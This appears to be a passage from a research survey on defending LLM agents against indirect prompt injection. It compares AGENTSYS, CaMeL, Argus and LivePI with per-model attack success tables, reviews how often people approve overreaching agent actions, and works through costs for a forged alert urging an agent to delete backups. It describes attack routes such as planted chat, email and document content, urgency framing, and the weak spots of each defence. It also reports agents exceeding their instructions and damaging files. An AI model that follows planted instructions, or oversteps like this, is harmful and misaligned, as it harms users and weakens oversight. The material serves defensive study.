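In AGENTSYS, Wen and colleagues keep the raw tool result away from the main agent. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields and types of data it expects. A temporary worker, which never sees the user's request, reads the result and returns only those fields. The worker can call more tools, but a validator that has seen the user's request and no tool output must approve any call that could change something. If the validator refuses, the system removes instruction-like text from the result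 and lets the worker try again.

This design stops a planted sentence from staying in the main context and influencing every later decision. In tasks with four or more tool calls, no attack succeeded. Isolation alone, without the validator or the cleaning step, reduced the overall attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.2%. However, the program checks only that the worker's answer has a valid format, so a text field can still carry the attacker's words. An adaptive attacker that targeted this weakness succeeded in 2.1% of cases overall and 6.9% in banking.

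The table compares these defences on AgentDojo. Utility is measured without an attack, and the last column gives the cost relative to an undefended agent.

| Defence and model | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: defended | Utility: undefended | Utility: defended | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0% | 57.6% | 38.0% | 14 times the time |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 0% | 63.5% | 30.0% | 7 times the tokens |
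| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 0% | 57.6% | 67.4% | 3 times the time |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0% | 85.6% | 80.4% | 2 times the time |
| AGENTSYS, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 0.8% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 4 times the tokens |

The CaMeL figures come from two teams that were promoting rival defences, He and colleagues and Wen and colleagues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, describes its loss of utility as comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning. AttriGuard's apparent gain in utility is nine tasks out of 92, which could be chance.

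Zhang and colleagues tested three attack styles, one of which marked its instructions as urgent or authoritative. That style succeeded 33.2% of the time against undefended GPT-4o, compared with 30.0% and 15.3% for the other two. The percentages imply that each style was run on a different group of tasks, so the gap cannot be attributed to the wording.

### Enforcement by the operating system

An agent that runs commands on a computer can do harm only by opening files, starting programs or making connections, and the operating system handles all of these. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) describe Argus, a defence they built at this level. It requires no changes to the agent or the model.

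Argus captures the user's request and has a model list the files and internet hosts the request names, along with what the agent may do to each. It then pauses any operation that would send data out, change files outside the working folder, or delete files that existed before the task began. Argus lets the operation proceed if the request covers it, and another model judges unclear cases. If an operation is refused, Argus ends only the process that attempted it, so the agent can try another way.

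Argus also tracks data. It marks any process that reads a password file, and the mark spreads to any process that receives data from a marked one. A marked process may send data freely only to destinations the user named. If one command reads a password and a later one tries to upload it, Argus can connect the two.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, running each five times and counting an attack as successful if any run succeeded.

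| Model | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: with Argus | Harmless tasks with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Utility fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Argus took about 21 milliseconds to start, not counting the time operations spend waiting for a judgement. It worked best when an attack ran an unusual command or opened an unexpected connection, and did much worse when the harmful step was an ordinary file read or web request.

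In the same tests, CaMeL failed to stop 57 of the 126 attacks on GPT-5.1, though it had a perfect record on AgentDojo. At most 15 of those attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL is designed to trust. The others may have succeeded because data that passes through free-form commands is hard to label.

Argus might not protect the shop's backups. If the engineer has authorised connections to a cloud provider's management service and the agent deletes the volume through it, the request appears to the operating system only as an encrypted message to a permitted address.

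### LivePI

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent, on a real virtual machine with working test accounts. The agent could use email, three chat services, the web and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The 169 attacks combined seven places for the planted content with twelve techniques and five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox or turning off the firewall. An attack counted as successful if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

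| Model | Group chats (15 attacks) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Code repositories (4) | Online tutorial (50) | All attacks (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

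The group-chat attacks succeeded every time partly because OpenClaw, the software around the model, gave messages from other chat members the same label as the user's own. Excluding group chats, the overall success rates range from 1.9% for Opus 4.6 to 22.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so correcting that label could prevent many of the successful attacks.

One attack goal in LivePI was a cryptocurrency transfer that the attack presented as urgent. LivePI does not measure the effect of urgency, because it has no calm version of the transfer and Zhao and colleagues break down their results by location instead of goal.

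Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence with two layers. The first searches incoming text for suspicious patterns, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions. The second applies fixed rules to each tool call, based on the tool, the details of the call and whether the agent has already handled sensitive data. It can allow the call, block it or send it to a person, and it follows the strictest rule that applies. For their test, they added seven rules for sensitive resources, including the wallet, firewall and email account.

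With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence blocked or escalated every tested attempt to complete a malicious goal. On 123 harmless tasks, it interrupted nine of the agent's 899 tool calls (1.00%), sending eight to a person and blocking one. Those interruptions could have affected as many as nine tasks, or 7%.

Zhao and colleagues caution that they tailored the rules to the benchmark's attacks and tested the defence on only one model. They also expect more interruptions when an agent handles more sensitive resources. They report an attack success rate of zero, but they count escalation to a person as a success for the defence, which assumes that the person will say no.

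### Whether people catch harmful actions

People often approve harmful actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment on AI agents that exceed their instructions. Participants who reviewed actions one at a time approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones they saw (40.3%). Among the first 94 participants, rules written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than reviewing each action did.

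In LivePI, 46 attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.3-Codex agent. If the defence had sent all 46 to people with that 40.3% approval rate, about 18 or 19 would have succeeded, and the attack success rate would have been 11% instead of zero. The true rate would be lower if the defence blocked many of the calls outright.

Frequent prompts also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

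Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. An urgent alert could therefore rush the reviewer even if it had no effect on the model. The paper suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For instance, a prompt to approve deleting a numbered storage volume may not mention that the volume holds the only backups.

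The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that requests people click through can create an "illusion of oversight". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and planting known errors to check that they are paying attention. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the agent's work.

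### When the emergency may be real

The urgent dashboard alert warned that the orders database would stop taking orders in ten minutes, and its most dangerous version recommended deleting the backups. Suppose that nine in ten such alerts are real, and that deleting the backups would end a real shortage at no further cost. Deleting them because of a false alarm would cost the shop $50,000, and each minute without orders would cost $1,000. These illustrative numbers favour acting quickly.

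If a share p of alerts is real, acting at once costs an average of (1 − p) × $50,000. A reliable check that finishes t minutes after the shop stops taking orders costs p × $1,000 × t. Checking is therefore cheaper when

t < 50(1 − p) / p.

With p = 0.9, the limit is about 5.6 minutes after orders stop, or more than 15 minutes after the alert. Even if 99% of alerts are real, the agent can use the full ten minutes and another 30 seconds.

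| Rule | Cost if the alert is false | Cost if it is real | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups at once | $50,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Check a reliable second source, taking one minute | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Take only reversible actions, here renting disk space for $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Ask an engineer who answers in 5 minutes | $20,150 | $0 | $2,015 |
| Ask an engineer who answers in 25 minutes | $20,150 | $15,000 | $15,515 |

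In the last two rows, the engineer approves every deletion in a real emergency and 40.3% of deletions in a false emergency, the rate from the permission experiment.

Here the agent can get a second source in seconds by reading the disk directly. The reading must not come from the same dashboard, because an attacker who forged one figure may have forged both. Even an accurate reading confirms only that the disk is short of space. An outsider who can upload files might really fill the disk, just as Pasquini and colleagues caused real errors to trigger an alert, and the reading would then support a harmful repair. The agent therefore has to check separately whether the backups are safe to delete.

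SUPERVISOR compared claims on web pages with facts in the user's request, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tested whether redundancy protects against branch steering. These tests involved pages and screens, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would handle a server alert with a deadline.

Reversible actions limit the damage from a mistake without requiring the agent to know whether the alert is true. Renting disk space wastes $200 if the alarm is false, whereas deleting the only backups may be permanent. But sometimes no reversible action will work, and the shop loses $1,000 a minute until somebody does something else. Some reversible actions also do harm while they last. The agent could pause the checkout and restart it later, but the shop would lose orders in the meantime, which may be what the attacker wanted.

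Several tested defences resemble this rule. Argus holds deletions of older files, and AGENTSYS requires approval when a worker tries to change something. The rules tested in *The Long Con on the Web* made agents take a safe, slower route whenever one existed. These defences sort actions by their effects, authorisation or available alternatives, criteria that only partly correspond to whether someone can undo the action.

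The value of escalation depends heavily on how quickly a person answers. With a 25-minute wait, asking the engineer leads to greater losses on average than deleting the backups at once if at least about two thirds of alerts are real. An attacker could time the attack for when the engineer is asleep. A quick answer may also be careless, particularly if the request to the engineer repeats the attacker's ten-minute deadline.

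LivePI tested whether a program would stop harmful actions or send them to a person, and the permission experiment tested whether people would refuse overreaching ones. Neither result shows how often a reviewer would approve an attacker's request under a deadline. None of the defence tests described here compare real emergencies with false ones, so they don't show how often a defence would delay a needed repair.

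The shop could combine the three rules by having the agent check the disk directly, rent extra space if the shortage was real, and leave the deletion to the engineer. At the assumed costs, a real emergency would cost $200, a false one would cost nothing, and the engineer would no longer have to decide within ten minutes.
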